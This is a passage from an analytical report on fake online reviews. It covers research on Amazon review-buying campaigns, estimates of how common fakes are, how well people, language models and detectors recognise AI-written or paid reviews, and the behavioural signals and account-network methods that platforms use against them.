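Posting fake negative reviews of a rival's product is less worthwhile on Amazon. The attacker has to pay full price for the product to get a verified review, and the customers it drives away may buy from one of many other sellers instead. For these reasons, He and colleagues expect few such attacks there. The argument doesn't apply to Google Maps, where people can post reviews without buying anything.

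Negative fake reviews can also help the product they are meant to hurt. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026), a study of Apple's App Store, found that fake reviews raised an app's sales rank within a week even when they were negative. One possible reason is that an app with more reviews looks more popular. The same may not be true of a restaurant or a kettle. A researcher quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *Why do consumers fall for fake online reviews?* says readers are more inclined to believe fake reviews when they are negative, and considers negative ones particularly damaging to the businesses they target.

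### Following 1,500 products that bought reviews

Most researchers who study fake reviews have to guess which ones are fake. He and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with the sellers' own advertisements. From October 2019 to June 2020, their research assistants picked posts from the Facebook groups more or less at random and found the products on Amazon, about 1,500 in all. They took the first and last posts about a product as the start and end of its campaign, and collected its reviews, prices, search position and sales rank throughout. They also tracked the reviews of 2,714 competing products.

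Only 14% of the products had ratings below four stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers. The average rating was 4.4, compared with 4.2 for competitors, though earlier campaigns that the researchers missed may have raised the average. The median product had 45 reviews and had been on sale for about five months. Almost none of the products belonged to a well-known brand, which fits the finding that Yelp ratings made no difference to chain restaurants. Where the researchers could trace the seller, 84% of the products came from sellers in China.

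During a campaign, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average rating of each week's new reviews rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5 at its peak, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results.

But many sellers cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, and some of the extra sales were to the paid reviewers themselves. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers who happened to start recruiting reviewers around then got little or nothing for their money. The researchers compared these sellers' 74 products with 1,307 whose sellers had started at other times. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they changed their prices, coupons or advertising.

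The sales ranks of products whose fake review campaigns Amazon's purge had wiped out got about 22% worse, probably because sellers tend to turn to fake reviews when sales are already falling. The ranks of the other products improved by about 16%. For example, a product ranked 10,000th would drop to about 12,200th in the first group and climb to about 8,400th in the second.

The group had only 74 products, which tended to be older and have more reviews than the rest. The researchers adjusted for these differences by matching similar products. They also repeated the calculation with false purge dates four weeks before and after the real one, and the difference between the groups disappeared, as it should if the purge caused it. The evidence that fake reviews raise sales is fairly strong, although the exact size of the effect is less certain.

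### Advertising or fraud?

Some economists have argued that fake reviews might be harmless or even useful. A good new product has no reviews, so few people buy it and it stays unreviewed. If its seller buys the first few reviews, genuine customers will find the product, like it and keep the rating high. On this view, a fake review works like an advertisement, and sellers of good products have the most to gain from it because their customers come back.

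The Amazon data mostly contradict this. Only 94 of the 1,500 products started recruiting in their first month on sale. Sales fell after the campaigns ended, and ratings ended up lower than when the campaigns began. New products did worst. Among those listed for less than 60 days when they started recruiting, one-star reviews made up more than 20% of the new reviews two months after the campaign ended.

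Part of that rise occurs because the share of one-star reviews goes up as soon as the paid five-star reviews stop. But that wouldn't explain ratings lower than before the campaign, and the complaints also changed somewhat. He and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a one-star review was written before or after a campaign. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the difference in wording was modest. The later reviews were more likely to mention that the product broke, stopped working or was a waste of money. The earlier ones tended to contain product-specific words, such as "duvet" or "earplug".

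Sellers could tolerate angry customers because Amazon was slow to delete fake reviews. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products in the study, and most of the deleted reviews seem to have been fake. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and most campaigns lasted less than a month. The products also kept most of their improved search position for at least two months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Fake reviews were probably profitable for many of these sellers, even though they didn't build a lasting business.

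### When fake praise backfires

Public penalties may make fake reviews less worthwhile. Yelp puts a "Consumer Alert" banner on the pages of businesses it suspects of manipulating reviews, typically for about 90 days. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports on a George Mason University study of these banners. The study suggests that businesses that use fake praise can damage their reputation and lose customers' trust.

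This doesn't contradict the Amazon results, because it concerns businesses that a platform has publicly accused. Amazon's sellers mostly just lost some reviews, and shoppers had no way of knowing. A business deciding whether to cheat would have to weigh what it gains while nobody notices against what it loses if somebody does. Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason, says that Yelp relies heavily on reports from customers and business owners, so the risk depends partly on how closely competitors watch.

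Badly written fake praise can also fail without any banner. Alma Economics tested this on 4,818 people in the UK with an imitation shopping site. Each participant chose among three similar products with the same price and a 4.5-star rating, and could read 25 reviews of each. For some participants, five of one product's reviews were fakes written by the researchers. Well-written fakes made people 3.1% more likely to choose the product, and clumsy ones made them 5.3% less likely. For products costing more than £80, the gain from well-written fakes was 9.2%.

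The participants weren't spending their own money, so they may have read less carefully than real shoppers. The experiment also measured only the effect of the text, whereas fake reviews on Amazon also raise a product's rating, review count and search position. Alma Economics estimates that the text alone harms UK consumers by £50 million to £312 million a year. Sellers can now use language models to write the praise, so fewer of them should be penalised for clumsy fakes than in 2023.

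### How common are fake reviews?

Published figures range from about a tenth of reviews to a half, and they don't all count the same thing.

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). In 2024 it removed 4.5 million, or about 7% of the 61 million it says were posted that year. The company says that people are using AI to deceive on a larger scale, which is plausible, but better detection would also raise the share removed. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* reports that automatic removals rose 53% in 2024, and that Trustpilot attributed the increase to its own improved systems.

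Google's figure is far larger but is a weaker measure of fake reviews. The company blocked or removed 292 million Maps reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion, so it rejected up to 23% of the total. However, Samantaray describes the rejected reviews as "policy-violating", and Google's policies also prohibit things like harassment and off-topic rants, which real customers can post too.

In the 2023 study for the UK government, Alma Economics estimated the share of fake reviews among those that shoppers can see. It trained a program on He and colleagues' data and ran it on 2.1 million reviews from nine shopping sites. The program classified between 11.1% and 12.9% of Amazon reviews as fake, depending on the type of product, and between 33% and 46% on the eight other sites. Weighting all nine sites by their number of reviews gives 15%, the top of the study's published range of 11%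 to 15%. The study's more cautious summary is "at least 10%".

Even this result is less certain than it sounds. Nearly nine in ten of the reviews came from Amazon, and those dated from 2018 or earlier. Alma Economics itself calls the results for the other sites only suggestive. The Facebook posts also showed which products had bought reviews, but not which of a product's reviews were bought. The program classified reviews largely by features of the product, such as how many reviewers it shared with other products, so it may have counted many honest reviews of a suspicious product as fake. Its reported accuracy of over 99.9% does little to rule this out, because reviews of the same product could appear in both the training and test data, and the program may have learned to recognise the products.

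Figures also tend to grow as people repeat them. *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, a policy paper from the British consumer group Which?, gives the government's estimate of 11% to 15% as "roughly one in seven", which is close to the upper end. *Fake and misleading reviews*, a March 2026 press release from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, says research suggests "up to 50%" of online reviews are fake. It cites Truth Engine, a vendor, and gives no method. "Up to 50%" would be true if half the reviews on a single site were fake, so readers can infer almost nothing about the average from it.

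It seems reasonable to guess that one in ten reviews on large shopping sites is fake, though the true share could well be half or double that. An average is also of limited use for analysing a particular product. The products in the Facebook study eventually lost 43% of their reviews, while an honest competitor on the same page of search results may have had hardly any fakes.

### Why removals don't measure what remains

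A platform can only count the fake reviews it finds. If it removes more this year than last, people may have posted more fakes, or the platform may have become better at finding them or deleted more honest reviews by mistake. The number of fakes left on the site depends on the share the platform catches, which nobody knows.

Trustpilot's figures for 2025 show how much this matters. Removing 7.8 million of 70 million reviews leaves 62.2 million. If every removed review really was fake, the rest follows from the share caught:

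| Share of fakes caught | Fakes submitted | Fakes left | Share of remaining reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 million | 0.9 million | 1% |
| 50% | 15.6 million | 7.8 million | 13% |
| 25% | 31.2 million | 23.4 million | 38% |

All three rows fit the same announcement. Trustpilot says automated systems catch more than 90% of the fake reviews, but this seems to mean that software, rather than staff or users, found more than 90% of the ones that were removed. The figure can't include fakes that nobody noticed, so it doesn't seem to support the top row. The Walrus' *Fake Reviews Have Become the Internet's Perfect Crime* concludes that there are very likely more fakes than even the experts realise.

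Some of the fake reviews left behind are obvious. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, Which? followed the accounts of suspected fake reviewers on Trustpilot. It found two reviews, posted within two days of each other, that said in French that the company and its reviews were fake, but ended with "Five stars!!!" One reviewer had also praised a business whose page already carried a Trustpilot warning about misleading behaviour. That business still had a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. Trustpilot removed suspected fakes from the businesses involved after Which? contacted it, and only then could they appear in its count of removed reviews.

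## Can people or programs recognise a fake review from its text?

People are poor at recognising fake reviews from the text alone. Programs have done much better in some tests, but their scores depend heavily on which reviews the researchers counted as fake. The text matters most to outsiders, such as a firm that analyses reviews copied from a shopping site, because they have little other information about the reviewers.

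### Which reviews are really fake?

Researchers need reviews already known to be fake or genuine to train a fake-review detector, and more of them to test it. They call these known labels ground truth, which is hard to get for fake reviews.

Readers' suspicions are a poor substitute for knowing which reviews are fake. *New Methods for Detecting Deceptive Product Reviews* (Kahn, 2015) quotes an Amazon review of argan oil by a man who noticed, while watching *Law & Order*, that his wife's face looked more radiant than usual. He asked if she was pregnant and learned about the oil. Most people would find this suspicious, but an outsider can't tell whether the seller paid for it. Kahn points out that some suspicious reviews are genuine and some fakes arouse no suspicion. A program trained on readers' judgments would therefore learn to predict which reviews readers find suspicious, and would repeat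 their mistakes.

Instead, researchers have mostly either paid people to write fake reviews or relied on a platform's own filter to identify which reviews are fake.

### Fakes made to order

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 people a dollar each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person had to imagine working in the marketing department of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels and write a realistic, positive review as if they had stayed there. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, of similar length. They left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which they considered more likely to be fake, but they couldn't confirm that the rest were honest.

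Three students then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and only the first did significantly better than guessing. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. They also barely agreed on which reviews were fake.

A program did far better. It worked like the kettle classifier, with a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, but the weights separated fake reviews from genuine ones instead of negative from positive. It classified 89.6% of the reviews correctly, and was tested only on hotels that it hadn't seen in training. Adding counts of psychological categories, such as words for emotions or family, raised this to 89.8%, not a significant improvement. A program that only counted parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, still reached 73%.

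The weights also show which words distinguished the fakes from genuine reviews. Genuine reviews contained more concrete and spatial words, like "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location". The fakes contained more words about the reviewer and the occasion, like "husband", "vacation" and "business", perhaps because it was hard for their writers to describe the layout of rooms they had never seen. They also used "I" and "my" more often. Earlier studies of lying had found the opposite, and Ott and colleagues suspect that their writers were stressing their own presence to seem credible. If so, words that help detect one kind of lie may not help detect another.

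Even 89.8% accuracy would produce many false positives on a site where most reviews are genuine. Suppose that 40 of the kettle's 400 reviews are fake and that a detector classifies 89.8% of each kind correctly. It would catch 36 of the fakes but also flag 37 of the 360 genuine reviews, so about half of the reviews it flagged would be genuine.

### Yelp's filter as the answer key

Researchers could test detection on reviews that people had posted of their own accord, because Yelp left the reviews its filter rejected publicly visible. For *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013), Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues collected about 64,000 reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants, 14% of which the filter had rejected. They counted the rejected reviews as fake and the rest as genuine.

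They then repeated the 2011 experiment as closely as they could, using four- and five-star reviews of popular hotels, with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews. Their version of the program reached 88.8% accuracy on the commissioned reviews but only 67.6% on Yelp's. When they trained it on the commissioned fakes and tested it on Yelp reviews, its accuracy was between 52.7% and 54.9%, barely better than guessing. Programs trained on commissioned fakes seem to learn patterns specific to those fakes, which are of little help in recognising the ones on Yelp.

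To find out why, Mukherjee and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the two kinds of review. Let F(w) be the share of all the words in the fake reviews that are the word w, let N(w) be the same share for the genuine ones, and let M(w) be the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σ F(w) log₂[F(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ N(w) log₂[N(w)/M(w)]

with each sum running over all words. It is 0 if both groups use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. The commissioned fakes differed from the TripAdvisor reviews by 0.274. For the comparable Yelp hotel reviews, the figure was 0.125. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the commissioned writers did a poor job, because they knew little about the hotels and had little to gain. The fake reviewers on Yelp wrote much more like ordinary customers, though they overused a few words such as "nice", "deal" and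 "price".

That explanation is plausible, but errors by Yelp's filter would have the same effect. Each genuine review that the filter rejects makes the "fake" group look more like the genuine one, and Yelp accepts that it rejects some genuine reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues trust the filter's labels mainly because the people who wrote the rejected reviews behaved oddly, for instance by posting many reviews in a day. But the researchers also suspect that the filter uses this kind of behaviour to pick which reviews to reject. If so, the odd behaviour is weak evidence that the labels are right.

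A program trained on Yelp's data learns to imitate Yelp's filter, so its score measures how often it agrees with the filter rather than how many fakes it catches. The experiment shows that the 2011 result doesn't carry over to the reviews that Yelp rejects. It can't show how well any program would detect fakes that Yelp misses, since those count as genuine in the data.

### Machine-written reviews before ChatGPT

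Language models partly solved the problem of ground truth, because researchers can generate as many machine-written reviews as they like and know where each one came from. These models also made fake reviews cheaper. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) cite earlier research that found human-written fake reviews on Yelp priced at $1 to $10 each. In 20 posts on a marketing forum, they themselves found an average asking price of $19.60.

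Researchers trained an older type of neural network on real Yelp reviews to write new restaurant reviews one character at a time. A second program then adapted the nouns to a particular restaurant. In a survey, 600 people largely failed to tell the generated reviews from real ones and rated them about as useful. Detectors of the time that relied on language also failed to tell them apart.

Yao and colleagues also proposed a defence that detects generated reviews by their character frequencies. A network of fixed size loses some detail of the reviews it learns from, so the frequencies in its output differ slightly from those in human writing. A program can measure the difference even if no reader would notice it. A larger network could shrink the difference, but Yao and colleagues found that the cost rose quickly while the benefit diminished. This defence assumed that attackers would have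 to pay to train their own network.

Two years later, attackers could start from a network that somebody else had trained. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, took the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's publicly released language model, and trained it further on Amazon and Yelp reviews. When given a real review, the model produced fake ones that kept its sentiment only about two thirds of the time. The rest were then filtered out by a sentiment classifier with 96% accuracy, the same technology that businesses use to analyse reviews.

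Eighty volunteers tried to pick the one real review from sets of four short reviews. They succeeded between 20.8% and 34.6% of the time, depending on the model and the site, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They rated the Amazon fakes from the retrained GPT-2 as slightly more fluent than the real reviews (3.23 against 2.95 out of 5), and the Yelp fakes as slightly less fluent (3.30 against 3.49).

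The detectors did better than the volunteers, but not well enough to be of much use. Adelani and colleagues measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fake reviews it misses equals the share of real reviews it wrongly flags. The best combination of three detectors had a rate of 22.5%. One of the three, Grover, had a reported accuracy of 92% at its original task, detecting machine-written news, but its equal error rate on these reviews was 40.7%, so a detector's performance on one kind of text is evidently a poor guide to its performance on another.

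Both experiments are now history. Current language models write far better than GPT-2 did and need no retraining to produce a review.

### A test with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues ran three studies with the same 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon. ChatGPT o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrote the other half from product details, with instructions based on the length, tone and typing errors of real reviews. The researchers called the Amazon reviews "real" and the ChatGPT reviews "fake", so a human-written review that a seller had paid for would count as real.

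In the first study, 288 adults in the UK judged all 50 reviews and were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 65.8% of the human-written reviews but only 35.8% of ChatGPT's, because they called most reviews real regardless of the source. Their average confidence was about 67%, and more confident participants were no more accurate. Younger participants did slightly better. Neither education nor familiarity with language models made a measurable difference.

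In the second study, seven language models judged the same reviews three times each. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, and together they caught 9% of the AI-written reviews. Grok-3 labelled every review real. ChatGPT o1 recognised a review it had generated in one of 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught the most AI-written reviews, 31%, but it also labelled most of the human-written reviews fake. The models reported an average confidence of 86%.

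The third study looked at which reviews caused the errors and found that people distrusted praise. As star ratings rose, fewer participants recognised human-written reviews as real (a correlation of −0.72, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and more of them caught AI-written ones (a correlation of 0.75). Fake complaints therefore fooled people more than fake praise did.

The language models tended to label longer reviews real, which made them more accurate on human-written reviews and less accurate on ChatGPT's. Tone can also mislead programs. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) found in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* that fake-news detectors often changed their classification of an article when only its sentiment changed.

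Meng and colleagues used only 25 AI-written reviews, all from one model, so their results can't give a precise accuracy for AI-written reviews in general. The human-written reviews also had more stars on average (4.4 against 3.9), so people who distrust praise would score lower on this set even if they had some ability to recognise AI writing.

Similar results elsewhere make the main finding more believable. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right about AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. However, it also reports that people who use language models every day for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the wording that gave it away. Meng and colleagues found no such advantage, but they tested much shorter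 texts, and few of their participants may have used language models that heavily.

### Do specialised detectors do better?

The result for language models is weaker evidence that machines can't recognise AI-written reviews, because Meng and colleagues tested general-purpose models without training them for the task. They cite a 2022 study by Salminen and colleagues in which people struggled to identify AI-written reviews but a model trained to do so did well. All seven models that Meng and colleagues tested are also old by now, and newer ones may do better.

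Many specialised detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can estimate the probability p of each word given the words before it. For a text of n words, the detector computes the perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln p]

If every word had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to generate likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human writing.

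Perplexity is unreliable for short texts. The kettle review "Sturdy kettle, but the lid leaks. Disappointing." has seven words. If six of them have a probability of 0.1 and the other has a probability of 0.0001, that one unusual word raises the perplexity from 10 to about 27. In a 100-word review whose other words all have a probability of 0.1, the same word would raise the perplexity only to 10.7. The average review in Meng and colleagues' sample of Amazon reviews had 30 words, so a detector has little text to analyse.

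Perplexity also depends on which model estimates it. Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*, describe this problem with DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and checks whether its perplexity rises. They report results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written text higher than a random human-written one. Guessing would give 0.5. DetectGPT's AUC was 0.92 when the model that wrote the text also estimated its perplexity, but about 0.6 on text from another model.

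A platform rarely knows which model a fake reviewer used, so Mao and colleagues tested detectors on models and kinds of text absent from the training data. They collected 20,000 texts of five kinds, including reviews and news, from people and five language models. In each of 25 rounds, they trained detectors on four of the models and four of the kinds, then tested them on the remaining model and kind. Eight existing detectors scored between 0.561 and 0.840 on average. Their own detector, designed to learn features of AI writing that stay the same across models and subjects, scored 0.888.

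An AUC of 0.888 is well above chance, so AI-written text does leave some trace, but it is too low for deleting reviews automatically. Mao and colleagues also tested their detector on Yelp reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model it had not been trained on, and the detector beat three leading alternatives. However, Gemini wrote those reviews by continuing the first 30 words of real ones. The average review in the Amazon sample is only 30 words long, so the test provides little evidence about short reviews.

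Commercial detectors have reportedly done better on longer text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, correctly labelled all 200 human-written texts and all the texts from three recent language models. A detector that makes no errors on 200 human-written texts could still have a false positive rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about five of the kettle's 360 genuine reviews, far fewer than the 37 in the earlier example, if the result held for product reviews.

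There are reasons to doubt that it would. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the same two detectors on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written. GPTZero's label differed on 118, and 108 of those were articles that it labelled human-written and Pangram labelled AI-written. Most reviews are also too short for some detectors. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) lists minimum lengths of 80 words for QuillBot, 350 characters for Copyleaks and 250 characters for GPTZero, while the kettle review has only 48 characters.

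In that study, the three detectors were 94% to 99.7% accurate on text from the Chinese language model DeepSeek. Their accuracy fell to between 52% and 71% after a program had paraphrased the text to sound more human. Another approach to detection is to have language models hide a statistical watermark in everything they write, but Meng and colleagues note that current watermarks don't work on texts as short as reviews.

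A good specialised detector can probably tell whether a language model wrote a long review that nobody has reworded. But none of these studies gives a business much reason to trust its result for an ordinary review of two or three sentences.

### AI-written doesn't mean fake

Even a perfect detector of AI writing could not reliably tell fake reviews from honest ones, because honest customers also use language models, for instance to turn notes into paragraphs or to write in a second language, and people still write fake reviews without AI.

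| | Written by a person | Written with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine experience | A buyer complains that the lid leaks. | A buyer notes the faults and has a language model write the complaint. |
| No genuine experience | A stranger praises the kettle for money. | The seller has a language model write the praise. |

An AI detector is designed to identify reviews written with a language model, but shoppers and businesses need to know which reviews are fake. Suppose again that 40 of the kettle's 400 reviews are fake, that a language model wrote half of those, and that one in ten of the 360 honest reviewers also used one. A perfect AI detector would flag 56 reviews, 36 of them honest, and miss the 20 fakes that people wrote.

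Light editing by AI makes human-written and AI-written text hard to tell apart. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), the commercial detector Originality.AI was 96% accurate on Arabic articles that were entirely human-written or entirely AI-written. When language models from Mistral or Google's Gemma family lightly polished human-written articles, the detector labelled about 88% of them AI-written. An honest review might also be labelled AI-written if the reviewer used a program to fix the grammar.

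Some detectors have a "mixed" label for such cases, but a platform must then decide how to treat those reviews. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before the release of ChatGPT, which are almost certainly human-written. Both detectors labelled very few of them "AI". GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" essays as AI-written and accepted less confident verdicts. A site that wanted to catch partly AI-written fakes would have to accept more false positives.

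Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites are open to automated fraud unless they can reliably verify purchases. They seem right that text alone is not enough to identify fake reviews, but verifying purchases would not stop all fraud, since the fake reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook were verified buyers.

Text can't settle the matter because a fake review and a genuine one may be identical. The most that a text-only program can do is to adjust the odds:

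odds of fake given the text = odds of fake beforehand × P(text | fake) / P(text | genuine)

If one in ten of the kettle's reviews is fake, the odds that a review is fake are 1 to 9 before its text is considered. Wording that is equally common in fake and genuine reviews leaves those odds unchanged. Wording that is three times as common in fakes raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, so the review is still probably genuine. Fake reviewers who imitate customers well bring the two frequencies closer together, and a better classifier can't undo that. To do better, a platform needs evidence beyond the text. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, adding the reviewers' behaviour to the text raised agreement with Yelp's filter from about 68% to about 86%.

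## What can platforms learn from reviewers' behaviour, and how do fake-review sellers adapt?

Paid reviewers can imitate a customer's writing fairly easily, but a customer's behaviour is harder to fake. To praise the kettle convincingly, a paid reviewer needs an account with a plausible history and, if the site checks for one, a record of buying the kettle. The reviewer also needs to avoid posting at the same time as many other paid reviewers. The platform can check all of this because it runs the accounts.

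### Signals outside the text

Amazon says its models analyse thousands of data points, including an account's sign-ins, review history and links to other accounts. Most of the signals that platforms and researchers describe fall into six kinds, each of which can also have innocent explanations.

| Signal | What looks suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Twenty reviews of the kettle arrive in two days. | The kettle was on sale that week. |
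| Ratings | A run of five-star reviews follows a one-star review. | Most buyers like the kettle. |
| Account history | An account reviews one product and never returns. | The customer rarely writes reviews. |
| Devices | Several accounts post from the same computer. | A family shares it. |
| Purchase records | The site has no record that the reviewer bought the kettle. | It was a present. |
| Networks | The same accounts review the same unrelated products. | They belong to neighbours who use the same local shops. |

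Platforms can sometimes also check the innocent explanation. For example, Amazon looks at whether a seller has been advertising, because advertisements bring in more buyers and therefore more reviews.

A reviewer's account history is weak evidence of whether a single review is fake. In 2024, 22 million people wrote their first Trustpilot review, according to TechInformed, and the site received 61 million reviews. Rejecting first reviews would therefore have removed at least 36% of the total. Account history is more informative when a platform looks at all of a business's reviews together. Which? found a page with a Trustpilot warning where almost all the praise came from one-time reviewers, a pattern that is very unlikely to be chance.

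To detect reviews written on a shared device, a platform must decide how similar two visits must look before it treats them as coming from one machine. *Millions of fake reviews blocked*, a case study by Fingerprint, which sells device-recognition software to Trustpilot, quotes the Trustpilot manager Sona Pakhchanyan on this choice. A strict threshold might link five reviews and a looser one 50. The looser threshold can expose a larger operation, but presumably also links more unrelated customers.

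### Promotion and repair

In *TOmCAT*, Kaghazgaran, Alfifi and Caverlee (2019) looked for signs that a product's reviews had been bought, using only the reviews' dates and star ratings. They began with RapidWorkers, a website where people do small tasks for money. From July 2016 they found 900 tasks that asked for reviews of 533 Amazon products. They marked reviewers of those products as suspicious if they had posted nearly the same text about different products. They also counted another 3,467 products as targets because each had at least seven reviews from the suspicious reviewers.

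The campaigns fell into two types. A promotion campaign begins as soon as a product goes on sale, so that the first real shoppers already see praise. A restoration campaign follows honest criticism and is meant to repair the rating. In February 2018, for example, a customer gave some false eyelashes one star because they were far too small, and four five-star reviews appeared over the next two days.

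Most campaigns involved only five to ten reviews, and the buyers refused to pay for duplicates, so the campaigns were much less conspicuous than dozens of reviews within a few minutes. Still, 78% of the targeted products had at some point received seven reviews within five days, compared with 40% of about 4,000 randomly chosen products. When a five-star review directly followed a one- or two-star review, it arrived on the same day in 71% of cases for the targeted products and 13% for the random ones.

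These differences probably overstate how much buying reviews affects their timing. The 3,467 products averaged about 750 reviews each, and the random ones only about 175. A popular product gets more reviews in any five days, and more on the day of a complaint, whether or not its seller pays for them. Even if the figures are accurate, a burst is weak evidence. If one product in ten had bought reviews, a burst of seven reviews in five days would raise the probability that a particular product had them from 10% to 18%.

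A program does better when it combines several signals. Kaghazgaran and colleagues trained a small neural network on features such as the gaps between reviews and the length of five-star runs after a complaint. In a test split about evenly between products targeted for bought reviews and random products, it classified 84% correctly but flagged 18% of the random ones. On a site where one product in ten had bought reviews, that error rate would mean that only about 35% of flagged products had them, though some of the random products in the test may also have had bought reviews.

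To test what would happen if sellers spread their reviews out, the researchers removed the timing features, and accuracy fell to 69%. A second program, which learned only from the order of the star ratings, raised accuracy to 79% but flagged 37% of the random products.

Spreading reviews out also hurts the seller because the rating recovers more slowly. Shoppers see the low score for longer, and dissatisfied customers have time to add more complaints. The eyelash seller could have waited a month to answer the one-star review, but would have lost sales in the meantime.

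### Finding a group of accounts

A platform can also look for accounts that review the same products. Suppose five people have written these reviews on a small shopping site:

| Reviewer | Kettle | Lamp | Yoga mat | Tripod | Phone charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Bob | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Cara | yes | yes | | yes | |
| Dev | yes | | | | yes |
| Finn | | | | | yes |

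The program first measures how much each pair of reviewers has in common:

overlap = products that both reviewed / products that at least one of them reviewed

Ann and Bob both reviewed the kettle, the lamp and the mat, out of four products that at least one of them reviewed, so their overlap is 3/4, or 0.75. Ann and Cara also have an overlap of 0.75, and Bob and Cara have 0.5. Dev's overlap is only 0.2 with Ann and 0.25 with either Bob or Cara.

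Next, the program links every pair of reviewers with an overlap of at least 0.5 and at least two shared products. The second condition excludes Dev and Finn, who score 0.5 because both reviewed the phone charger and Finn reviewed nothing else. Half the site's customers own that charger, so having it in common is not suspicious. The remaining links leave Ann, Bob and Cara as a group.

Finally, it checks what share of each product's reviews the group wrote. Ann, Bob and Cara wrote three of the kettle's four reviews and all the reviews of the lamp, the mat and the tripod, so an investigator would start with those four products. They wrote none of the charger's reviews. Dev's review of the kettle isn't suspicious, even though the other three are.

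On a real site, the program would have to give more weight to obscure products than to bestsellers, because two strangers are unlikely to review the same obscure products by chance. It could also check whether the reviews appeared around the same time. Amazon uses graph neural networks, which compute a representation of each account from the accounts and products connected to it. These networks can learn suspicious patterns from known cases, so nobody has to choose a threshold like 0.5 by hand.

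The method can't link accounts that have each posted only one review. A broker could evade it by using every account once, but would then need a constant supply of new accounts. A business praised almost entirely by new accounts also looks suspicious. Fake reviewers may also rate products nobody paid them to rate. For both reasons, group membership is better evidence against the accounts than against the businesses they reviewed.

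### A fake firm with 4.6 stars

In May and June 2022, Which? tested the platforms by inventing a company, Gold Lion Labs, that claimed to sell PCR tests. It found a broker called Xealme through a Google search and hired it. Brokers charged as little as £4 a review, and Xealme claimed to have produced nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers.

The fake firm gained 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot within three weeks. Its score reached 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category. The broker also added 19 reviews on Google within a week and 19 on Facebook within five days, 11 of them in a single day.

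The Facebook reviewers were easy to connect because the 19 profiles had reviewed 168 other businesses in common patterns. Which? found that all of them had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. They were unlikely to be neighbours reviewing a local restaurant, since they had also rated businesses in Britain, Texas and Canada. Some used photographs stolen from real people, including an estate agent in Massachusetts whose pictures showed his wife and children.

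Facebook's main failure was therefore that it was slow to act on the evidence. Which? reported 29 fake profiles, and Facebook at first removed only 18. It removed the rest more than a month after the report, following further pressure. A mobile mechanic in west London whose page was part of the network gained nearly 30 more reviews after Which? reported its findings.

Xealme posted more slowly on Trustpilot than on the other two sites and told Which? that Trustpilot doesn't like people buying reviews. It may have been trying to avoid a burst of reviews there, though Which? didn't establish the reason. If so, Trustpilot's checks delayed the fake firm by about two weeks but didn't stop it.

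The test involved one main broker and is more than four years old. Trustpilot has since introduced software that looks for signs of purchased reviews, and it says automated systems screen every review before publication. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence of how a fake firm would do on the site today.

### A contest of costs

A platform doesn't have to stop every fake review to make them a bad investment. Each removal raises the price of the reviews that survive:

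cost per surviving review = cost of posting one / share that survive

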